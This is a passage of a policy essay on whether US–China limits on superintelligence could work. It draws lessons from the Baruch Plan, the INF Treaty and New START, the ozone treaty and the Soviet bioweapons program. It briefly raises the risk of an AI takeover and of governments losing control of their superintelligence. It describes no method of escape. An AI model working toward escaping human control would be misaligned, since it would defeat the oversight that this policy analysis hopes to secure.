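An agreement can rely on several imperfect checks if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of Brundage's six checks has only a 40% chance of detecting a secret project in time. If their failures were independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be about 5%. In practice the chance would be higher, because a project on a closed military base might escape the inspectors, the monitoring devices and the whistleblowers together.

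With the payoffs in the earlier game, checks can deter cheating even when they are far from reliable. When the danger is 5% or 8%, a state gains 5 by secretly breaking a mutual promise, but ends up with −11.8 if its rival notices early and starts racing too. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the promise once the chance of early detection exceeds 30%. If the cheater's head start still gave it a 75% chance of winning the race, that threshold would be about 50%.

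Governments would also have to respond sensibly to early signs of cheating. If inspectors examined 1,000 data centers and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would raise ten false alarms. A government that restarted its own program at each alarm would destroy the agreement even though nobody had cheated. The two sides would need a routine for asking questions, visiting the site and waiting for an answer, and the wait would have to be shorter than a training run.

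Even a weak initial agreement could gain some time. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research into new capabilities at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to build a more lasting agreement. The United States and China could begin checking each other without new technology, by exchanging lists of their large data centers and chip totals and comparing them with satellite pictures and sales records. This would make it much harder for either government to hide a project with hundreds of thousands of chips, though it would not reveal a hidden training run of 10^24 operations. Each government would also learn how honestly the other reports.

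## What nuclear arms control shows

The Americans and the Soviets trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now, but they ended up exchanging lists of their missiles and letting each other's officers check them. Getting there took 42 years from the bombing of Hiroshima. These were the main attempts, before and after:

| | What it covered | How the parties would check | What became of it |
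|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | UN ownership and inspection | Failed at the UN that December |
| Hotline, 1963 | Emergency messages | Nothing to check | Still in place |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspectors in states without the weapons | In force, but North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
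| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Shared data, inspectors and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Shared data, inspectors and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

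### An offer made from ahead

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan. The group thought inspections would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

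The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN that June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, with no Soviet right to veto it. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the Americans gave up anything, so the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then dropped the plan. Henry Wallace, President Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about their uranium and about the state of their research, and that Baruch was asking for both first.

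The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. The Americans would destroy their bombs within three months, and each government would punish its own violators. In December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could veto it in the Security Council.

Neither government seems to have wanted an agreement very much. In August 1945, Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, shows that in November 1946, after an adviser warned that the Soviets appeared to oppose the whole idea, he approved a call for permanent international inspection. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Stalin's public support for control was therefore poor evidence of what he would accept,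 and Xi's calls for human control of AI may be no better as evidence of what Xi would accept.

American officials overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. If Truman's officials had believed the advisers, they would have expected their monopoly to lose its value soon and might have offered more for an agreement.

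A better offer might still have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. For example, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. A study cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

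### A hotline and a list of accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin took hours to arrive. The Soviets had proposed better communications that July, but only as part of a disarmament program that they refused to split up, according to *Hotline*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. In December the Americans suggested taking such measures one at a time, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement six months later.

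Both sides wanted to avoid an unintended war, and the hotline didn't require either of them to give up a weapon. It was a teletype cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki (Smithsonian Magazine, *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*, 2013). President Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that larger agreements would follow. A partial ban on nuclear tests followed within two months, though fear from the Cuban missile crisis the previous October probably contributed more to it than the cable did.

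A less famous agreement from 1971 is a better model for the planned channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. This settled which incidents they had to report, which the American and Chinese governments have not yet done for AI. Reporting an accident was embarrassing, but it was in each side's interest because its rival might otherwise have mistaken an unexplained explosion for an attack.

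### Keeping the weapon from others

By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Kennedy had feared there might be 15 or more within another decade. The Soviets especially feared a West German bomb. The Americans worried that a small war between new nuclear states could draw them in. These fears were enough for the two rivals to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, while the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam and seven weeks before Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia.

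The United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German crew members, and both it and the Soviet Union promised to share civilian nuclear technology and negotiate about disarmament. Other countries made most of the concessions by renouncing nuclear weapons and admitting inspectors. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did much of what its sponsors wanted.

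Nuclear inspections were weak at first. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors concentrated on sites governments had declared, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb in buildings next to them. After the discovery in 1991, many countries accepted a protocol that lets inspectors look for hidden facilities. Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited inspection system for AI early and make it easy to strengthen, since all the best nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

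The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did not restrain its two main sponsors, the United States and the Soviet Union. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, and nearly all of them belonged to those two countries. The United States and China might likewise find it fairly easy to agree that nobody else should build a superintelligence, but that agreement would not restrain the two countries most likely to build one.

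### Limiting what satellites could see

By 1972 each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. If one had built a good defense against missiles, the other would have built more missiles to overwhelm it. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed each side only two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. Both governments deliberately left most of their cities undefended and in return avoided an expensive arms race that neither expected to win.

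SALT I, signed on the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It let the Soviets keep about 1,600 launchers on land, compared with 1,054 for the Americans, who had more bombers and better technology. Baker writes that the Soviets refused inspections because they feared spying, so each side checked the other by satellite.

Satellites could count missile launchers but not the warheads inside each missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. The United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile, and it more than doubled its long-range arsenal during the 1970s without breaking the agreement. A treaty that limits the number of AI chips could fail in the same way if developers learn to do much more with each chip.

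### How Reagan and Gorbachev changed their minds

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 as an opponent of the latest arms treaty and began a large military buildup. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, and he said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He did not need to be persuaded that the weapons were terrible, but his view of the Soviets and his sense of urgency seem to have changed.

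Much of the evidence comes from the autumn of 1983. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In early November some Soviet officers apparently feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious the scare was. On 18 November the defense secretary and the top American general briefed Reagan on the complete US plan for nuclear war. That day he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to reassure them. In his memoirs he wrote that he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America.

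In January 1984, Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He also faced an election that year and a large peace movement, and a stronger military had improved his negotiating position, so the film and the briefing don't fully explain the change. Still, the diary is good evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time and it fits what he did next.

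Gorbachev may be the more useful case for AI, because scientific predictions helped to persuade him. In 1983 scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter", which could starve the attacker's own people even if the victim never fired back. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of American and Soviet scientists were a great stimulus to act. A politician's memory of his own motives is weak evidence, and the Soviet Union's economic troubles gave him another reason to cut military spending. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 also showed him radiation that his government could not contain. But his account suggests that a leader can take a shared catastrophe seriously before anyone has seen it happen, at least when scientists from his own country confirm the danger.

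Persuading Trump about AI looks harder than persuading Reagan about the Soviets, because Reagan already believed in the danger. The experience of 1983 suggests that it would be worth having Trump's own officials brief him privately, and giving him credible evidence that Xi is afraid too.

### From Geneva to the destruction of 2,692 missiles

At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. In Reykjavik the following October, they discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed over Reagan's plan for a missile defense in space, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory. Reagan offered to share the finished system, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. China's leaders would probably respond similarly to an American promise to share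 the benefits of a superintelligence.

Four months later Gorbachev agreed to treat intermediate-range missiles separately. He wanted to be rid of American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and Reagan wanted to be rid of the Soviet missiles aimed at America's allies. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that neither side should have any such missiles. Many people assumed he expected a refusal, since the Soviets had already deployed their missiles and the Americans had not. His proposal became the basis of the INF Treaty in December 1987. Even an offer made partly for show can therefore be useful when a new leader takes it up.

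By June 1991, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. The Soviets accepted the larger cut because the treaty left neither side with any missiles of the banned types and removed the American weapons they feared most. This is encouraging for AI, where any common limit would also require one side to give up more than the other. But the treaty removed only a few percent of the two arsenals, and each side could still destroy the other.

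The Soviets had also dropped their objection to inspectors. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and visiting officers counted and measured them. Each side also used satellites to look for undeclared missiles, and kept guards permanently outside a missile factory in the other's country. In 1991 START I extended inspections to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Under New START, soft covers hid the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker finds that the best system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure in detecting violations.

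### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States had detected a violation. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, Russia denied it, and five years of complaints did not settle the dispute. American officials also disliked that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019.

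George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted defenses, which the treaty did not allow, against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia abandoned another arms treaty the next day and later developed weapons meant to get past American defenses. In both cases, the rise of a third country made an agreement between two rivals less attractive, and the same could happen to an agreement between the United States and China if another country became strong in AI.

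New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, nearly 30% below the ceiling set in 2002, according to AFP's *End of nuclear treaty marks changing times for world powers* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. As the treaty neared expiry, Putin offered to keep observing its limits, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in January, "If it expires, it expires." He wanted a new treaty, and his administration wanted China in it.

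The treaty expired on 5 February. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that no treaty now caps long-range nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972. Each government has also lost a source of information about the other. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* that inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces and had helped the Russians understand America's.

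So far a promise to talk has replaced the limits. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the Geneva sentence of 1985 in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. But Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger powers first make deep cuts. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to speak of a resumed dialogue on nuclear arms control, Lenta.ru reported.

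The 1985 Geneva statement led to results because both leaders wanted them. The five original nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the statement alone is a poor predictor of what governments will do.

The decay of the treaties shows that governments can't rely on any agreement to last forever. Even so, the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, and the world's arsenals are still less than a fifth of their peak. An AI agreement that lasted only about three years could be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control more capable systems.

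### Whether the comparison helps

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers concepts such as deterrence, shows what has failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake.

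AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling who gets AI. It proposes building instead on the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Those bodies suit ordinary AI products well, but none was designed to stop two great powers from racing. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, finds some parallels valuable and others irrelevant. Telling them apart requires asking which features of nuclear weapons made agreement possible, and whether AI has them.

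### Visible danger and countable weapons

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everybody what an atomic bomb does. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) names deep fear of nuclear war as one of the main motives for the NPT and its inspectors. No AI has done anything comparable, and experts still disagree about whether one could. But the Baruch Plan failed even after the destruction of two cities, and Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb's effects much. Leaders made more progress on arms control after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 put them in danger themselves.

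*Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research center CISAC, says AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and warns against repeating the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Nuclear winter is also the better comparison for the argument from self-interest, because it would harm the attacker even if no one retaliated.

Governments could count missiles because they are large, but AI software is easy to copy and hide, so inspectors would have to count chips instead. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, this would be no harder than nuclear verification was. AI Frontiers replies that tracking chips would work less well than tracking enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Baker's case is strong for the largest projects today, but it will weaken because a given AI ability needs less computing power each year, while a bomb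 always needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Private owners and civilian customers

The missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev destroyed belonged to their governments and had no customers. Private companies build frontier AI, so a president who promised to limit it would first have to restrain businesses with investors, lobbyists and millions of users. That makes the promise harder to make and easier to doubt. There is some precedent for international oversight of private companies. Inspectors regularly enter commercial nuclear power stations under the NPT, and their operators have come to accept this.

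AI's civilian value is a bigger difficulty. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, while AI is useful in nearly every industry. The NPT accommodated civilian uses by offering help with them to countries that accepted inspection. An AI agreement could leave existing products alone and restrict only the most capable new systems. However, a model that writes excellent software for customers can also help build its successor, so the line between peaceful and dangerous use would be harder to draw than it is for uranium.

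### Years of negotiation

SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the INF Treaty took six. Missiles changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls to a third each year, it falls about 700-fold in six years, and a compute threshold written at the start of such talks would be useless by the end. The hotline, which took six months, is a more realistic model for a first agreement on AI. A later treaty would need thresholds that technical experts could change without sending the treaty back to legislatures. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors adopted new methods much faster when a majority vote was enough.

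### Agreeing before anyone has the weapon

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals only after both had large ones. Hatz cites the same study's view that even the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then neither could win a war, and a government that could retaliate after any attack gained little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI would stop being valuable. An agreement on superintelligence would also have to come before either side had built it, as the Baruch Plan would have come before the Soviets had a bomb.

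Governments have sometimes renounced nuclear weapons in advance. In 1967 the superpowers banned them from orbit before either had stationed any there, and dozens of countries joined the NPT without ever building a bomb. But the superpowers saw little military use for bombs in orbit, and many of the other countries had a powerful ally to protect them. Neither condition holds for a government that thinks the first superintelligence will determine who rules the world.

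No Cold War government was in the position of one that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence. American leaders feared Soviet missiles much more than their own. The nearest parallel is the effort to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches, where each side was safer if its rival's weapons were well guarded. Hatz describes a study of American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that complicated methods required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them could expose sensitive information. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably be more complicated than any lock on a warhead, so two rivals might find it easier to agree not to build a superintelligence than to help each other build one safely.

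## What the ozone treaty and the ban on biological weapons show

Governments have twice agreed to give up a whole class of products because those products could harm everyone, including their makers. Both agreements relied more on self-interest than on trust. In 1987 governments began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the phase-out is now almost complete. In 1972 they banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union, which had helped write the ban, went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history.

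### A danger from spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are neither flammable nor poisonous, which made them well suited to refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage continues long after production stops.

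*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2007), describes how producers resisted. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC maker, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". Americans still cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most of them. European governments did little. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports and listened to its own large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. In 1983 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, similar to the one it already had at home.

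In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The next year DuPont, which had made progress on substitutes for CFCs, came out in favor of an international limit on CFCs. Its reasons are still unclear, but it probably expected to sell the substitutes abroad, and European officials suspected that American companies had developed them in secret. American rules had already taken away part of these companies' CFC business, so they had less to lose from a worldwide limit than their European competitors.

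### What the United States stood to gain

The EPA estimated what the treaty would be worth to the United States alone. Sunstein reproduces its figures from *Environment and Statecraft*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett. They are in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | The United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

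Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die of it by 2165. Acting alone would have paid for itself about 65 times over. The United States therefore did best to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even an official who gave the science only a 2% chance of being right should have supported the cuts, because the break-even point was about 1.5%.

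The United States still needed other countries. By 2050, according to the same projections, the world would lose 15.7% of its ozone without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100 the losses would be 50%, 49% and 1.2%. American cuts alone would have delayed the damage without preventing most of it, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing.

The EPA may have wanted large numbers, and much of the benefit was more than a century away. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's view that cost-benefit analysis explains the treaty. Such analysis can't explain everything, since Americans had stopped buying the sprays a decade before anyone produced this table. But Reagan's officials were divided in 1987, when the budget office was skeptical of strong controls, and a similar study by the president's economic advisers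 helped settle the argument. Fear of cancer put ozone on the agenda, and the low cost of acting made it easy for a president who disliked regulation to agree.

### How the treaty drew in other countries

In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between the Americans, who had proposed cuts of 95%, and the Europeans, who wanted a freeze. Many other countries had less to gain on balance than the United States, so the protocol gave them additional reasons to join.

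The ozone treaty barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. A country that stayed out to sell cheap refrigerators would therefore lose customers each time another country joined. Members never had to carry out this threat. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, argues that outsiders believed it because members had their own reason to follow through, which was to stop CFC production from moving abroad.

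Poorer countries got more time and, later, money. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it. From 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and by 2009 richer countries had put more than $2.5 billion into it. In Barrett's analysis, the fund and the trade ban worked together. The ban penalized poor countries for staying out, and it would have looked like bullying if the fund had not made sure that they lost nothing by joining.

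The treaty also gave companies a reason to keep developing alternatives to CFCs. Panels that included industry experts told governments which uses of CFCs had a workable substitute, and governments then tightened the limits, so a company that found a better chemical could expect a market for it. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries had also seen the opportunity, and governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

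Every country has now ratified the ozone treaty, and the world has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, under current policies, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

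At least one group of producers cheated. In 2018 American scientists found that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The scientists could detect the increase without inspectors because CFCs from any factory mix into air that a station in Hawaii can sample. This monitoring costs money to maintain. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

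### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were of little use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their spread depends on the weather, and they may infect the side that releases them. American nuclear weapons could already deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so an American program that proved they worked would mainly have helped poorer countries that could not afford a nuclear bomb.

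Nixon warned in public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and people now say similar things about superintelligence. But he could act on the warning more easily because his generals hardly wanted the weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty that would ban research on biological weapons and provide for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional committee in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviets did not accept foreign inspectors at the time. The Americans had already given up their biological weapons and thought they had little to lose from a ban that nobody could check. Inspection would also have been difficult, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a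 vaccine or a weapon. Under the final treaty, a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

### What the Soviet Union did after signing

Late in 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, many of them run by Biopreparat, an organization that posed as civilian. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed near. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that by 1987 Biopreparat alone could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week. Its scientists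 were also altering germs to resist Western antibiotics.

Historians are still not certain why the Soviets did this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives several likely reasons. Soviet biologists had fallen behind in genetic engineering and knew that promising new weapons was the surest way to get money for it. They claimed that the Americans were doing the same. The generals tended to copy any new Western technology, and the leadership expected to keep the program secret. Secrecy also made the weapons more valuable, because no enemy could prepare a vaccine against a germ it did not know about.

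The American government may have made Soviet suspicion worse. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, a double agent went on feeding Moscow the false story that the United States still had a secret program. The operation had begun years earlier to mislead Soviet scientists, and the people running it had not told the rest of the government. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the false story did not affect their decision. Zilinskas gives more weight to Soviet fears of American research, and thinks false intelligence could have helped win over doubtful generals. With inspections, the Americans could have shown that they had stopped. Without them, Soviet scientists who wanted money could say whatever they liked about the American program.

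In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat and continued its biological weapons program. This is a reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would make governments more cautious. A government that can hide an accident could also respond by improving its safeguards and continuing the same work.

American and British officials did not learn how large the program was until late 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected. They raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied it, even though he had by then accepted inspectors at his missile bases. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised visits to Russia's military laboratories, but talks on the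 visits petered out by 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

### Where the shared interest gave out

A Soviet planner could accept that an uncontrolled epidemic would be bad for everyone and still want biological weapons. Many of the Soviet scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought that China was the target. If so, Zilinskas reasons, planners would have avoided smallpox, which could have spread to the countries around China, and chosen something less contagious, such as the Marburg virus. A government that worries about harm to itself may try to make a weapon safer to use instead of giving it up. An AI developer that believes its own system will stay under control reasons the same way, and may be just as hard for outsiders to dissuade.

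The United States held back because doing so suited it even if the Soviets cheated, while the Soviets cheated because they saw an advantage in being the only ones with the weapons. In the game set out earlier, this happens when one player thinks restraint is best whatever the rival does and the other thinks racing alone would benefit it. Appeals to the common danger could not reconcile these views, and nothing in the treaty made cheating less attractive.

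The Americans were lucky that Soviet cheating on the biological weapons convention mattered so little. They kept their nuclear weapons throughout, and the Soviets never used their biological weapons in a war. A country whose rival secretly built a superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent. A defector exposed the Soviet program seventeen years after the convention was signed, and an AI agreement that took that long to expose a cheater would be worthless.

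The convention has still done some good. More than 180 countries belong to it, few are suspected of having biological weapons, and none admits to wanting them. But it has no inspectors. Members spent years drafting a system of visits, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defense laboratories. American AI companies would also object to visits that put their secrets at risk.

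### Kyoto and the price of joining

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Sunstein cites an influential estimate that this would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, in 1990 dollars. Cutting its emissions without other countries would have cost it the same and brought almost no benefit. The expected return on each dollar spent was less than four cents for Kyoto, compared with about $170 for the ozone treaty.

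These estimates are much easier to dispute than those for ozone, because they depend heavily on how much weight an economist gives to future generations and to the chance of a sudden catastrophe. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the benefits should exceed the costs for the world as a whole if countries made the cuts in the cheapest way. But senators compared costs and benefits for Americans, and none publicly supported ratification.

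Many countries that did join had promised little. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when economic collapse had already reduced them to 70% of that level, so it could sell its unused allowance. Germany accepted an 8% cut when the closure of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10%. China and India accepted no limits at all. Canada had made a demanding promise, and by 2006 its emissions were 28% above its target. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could avoid it by refusing to take part in that period, and Canada left the protocol altogether.

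The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying allowances from others, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. Barrett argues that a treaty can easily attract members and have them comply if it asks them to change very little. He advises negotiators to work out what they can enforce before they decide what to demand. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if Washington and Beijing set a limit above anything their companies planned to build, because both would then comply without making anyone safer.

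### The conditions for success and where AI stands

Barrett's comparison of the two environmental treaties, together with the Soviet case, suggests five conditions that make such an agreement likely to work.

| Condition | Ozone | Biological weapons | Kyoto | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed harm | Yes | Yes, but planners hoped to direct it at others | Yes, but not how much it would cost each country | Partly |
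| Cheap substitutes | Yes | Only for nuclear powers | No | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | No, a small laboratory is enough | No | Met now |
| Penalties for staying out | Yes | No | No | Not at all |
| Checks | Yes, from air samples | No | Yes, but with weak penalties | Partly |

Agreement on the harm from AI is growing, as the warnings from Burnham's advisers and the essay in *Qiushi* show, but nobody can say how many deaths to expect from making a model 1% more capable. By 1971, scientists could already estimate that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Even so, the governments at Montreal acted before they had full proof, since a NASA panel did not confirm that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole until 1988. They could act early because CFCs were cheap to replace. A government that has to give up a possible victory over its main rival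 will demand much better evidence.

Existing AI products and specialized systems could provide much of what customers want from more powerful ones, but a general who wants superiority over China has no substitute. AI companies are also in a different position from DuPont, which could sell a new chemical to everyone who had bought the old one. Under a limit, an AI company would have to keep selling roughly what it sells today. It might earn good profits and save a lot of money on research, but a ban would not give it a new product to sell.

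No AI agreement exists, so countries face no penalty for staying outside one. American chip controls apply to China whatever limits it accepts, so they give it no incentive to join an agreement. A ban on selling chips to outsiders could protect an agreement between the United States and China but would not bring either country into it. The Montreal Protocol had the advantage that the largest user of CFCs wanted the treaty most.

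Satellites and chip records could reveal the largest AI projects, but neither government has agreed to let the other inspect one. A hidden training run also releases nothing that an atmospheric monitoring station in Hawaii could detect. In this respect, AI is more like biological weapons than ozone-depleting chemicals, because the dangerous work looks like ordinary work and takes place indoors.

AI fully meets only one of the conditions, a small number of producers, and that may not last. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, more companies and countries will be able to build frontier models, and an agreement between the United States and China alone will no longer be enough. Trump and Xi could already use their control over today's developers to help meet the other conditions, for example by each admitting the other's inspectors to a single large data center.
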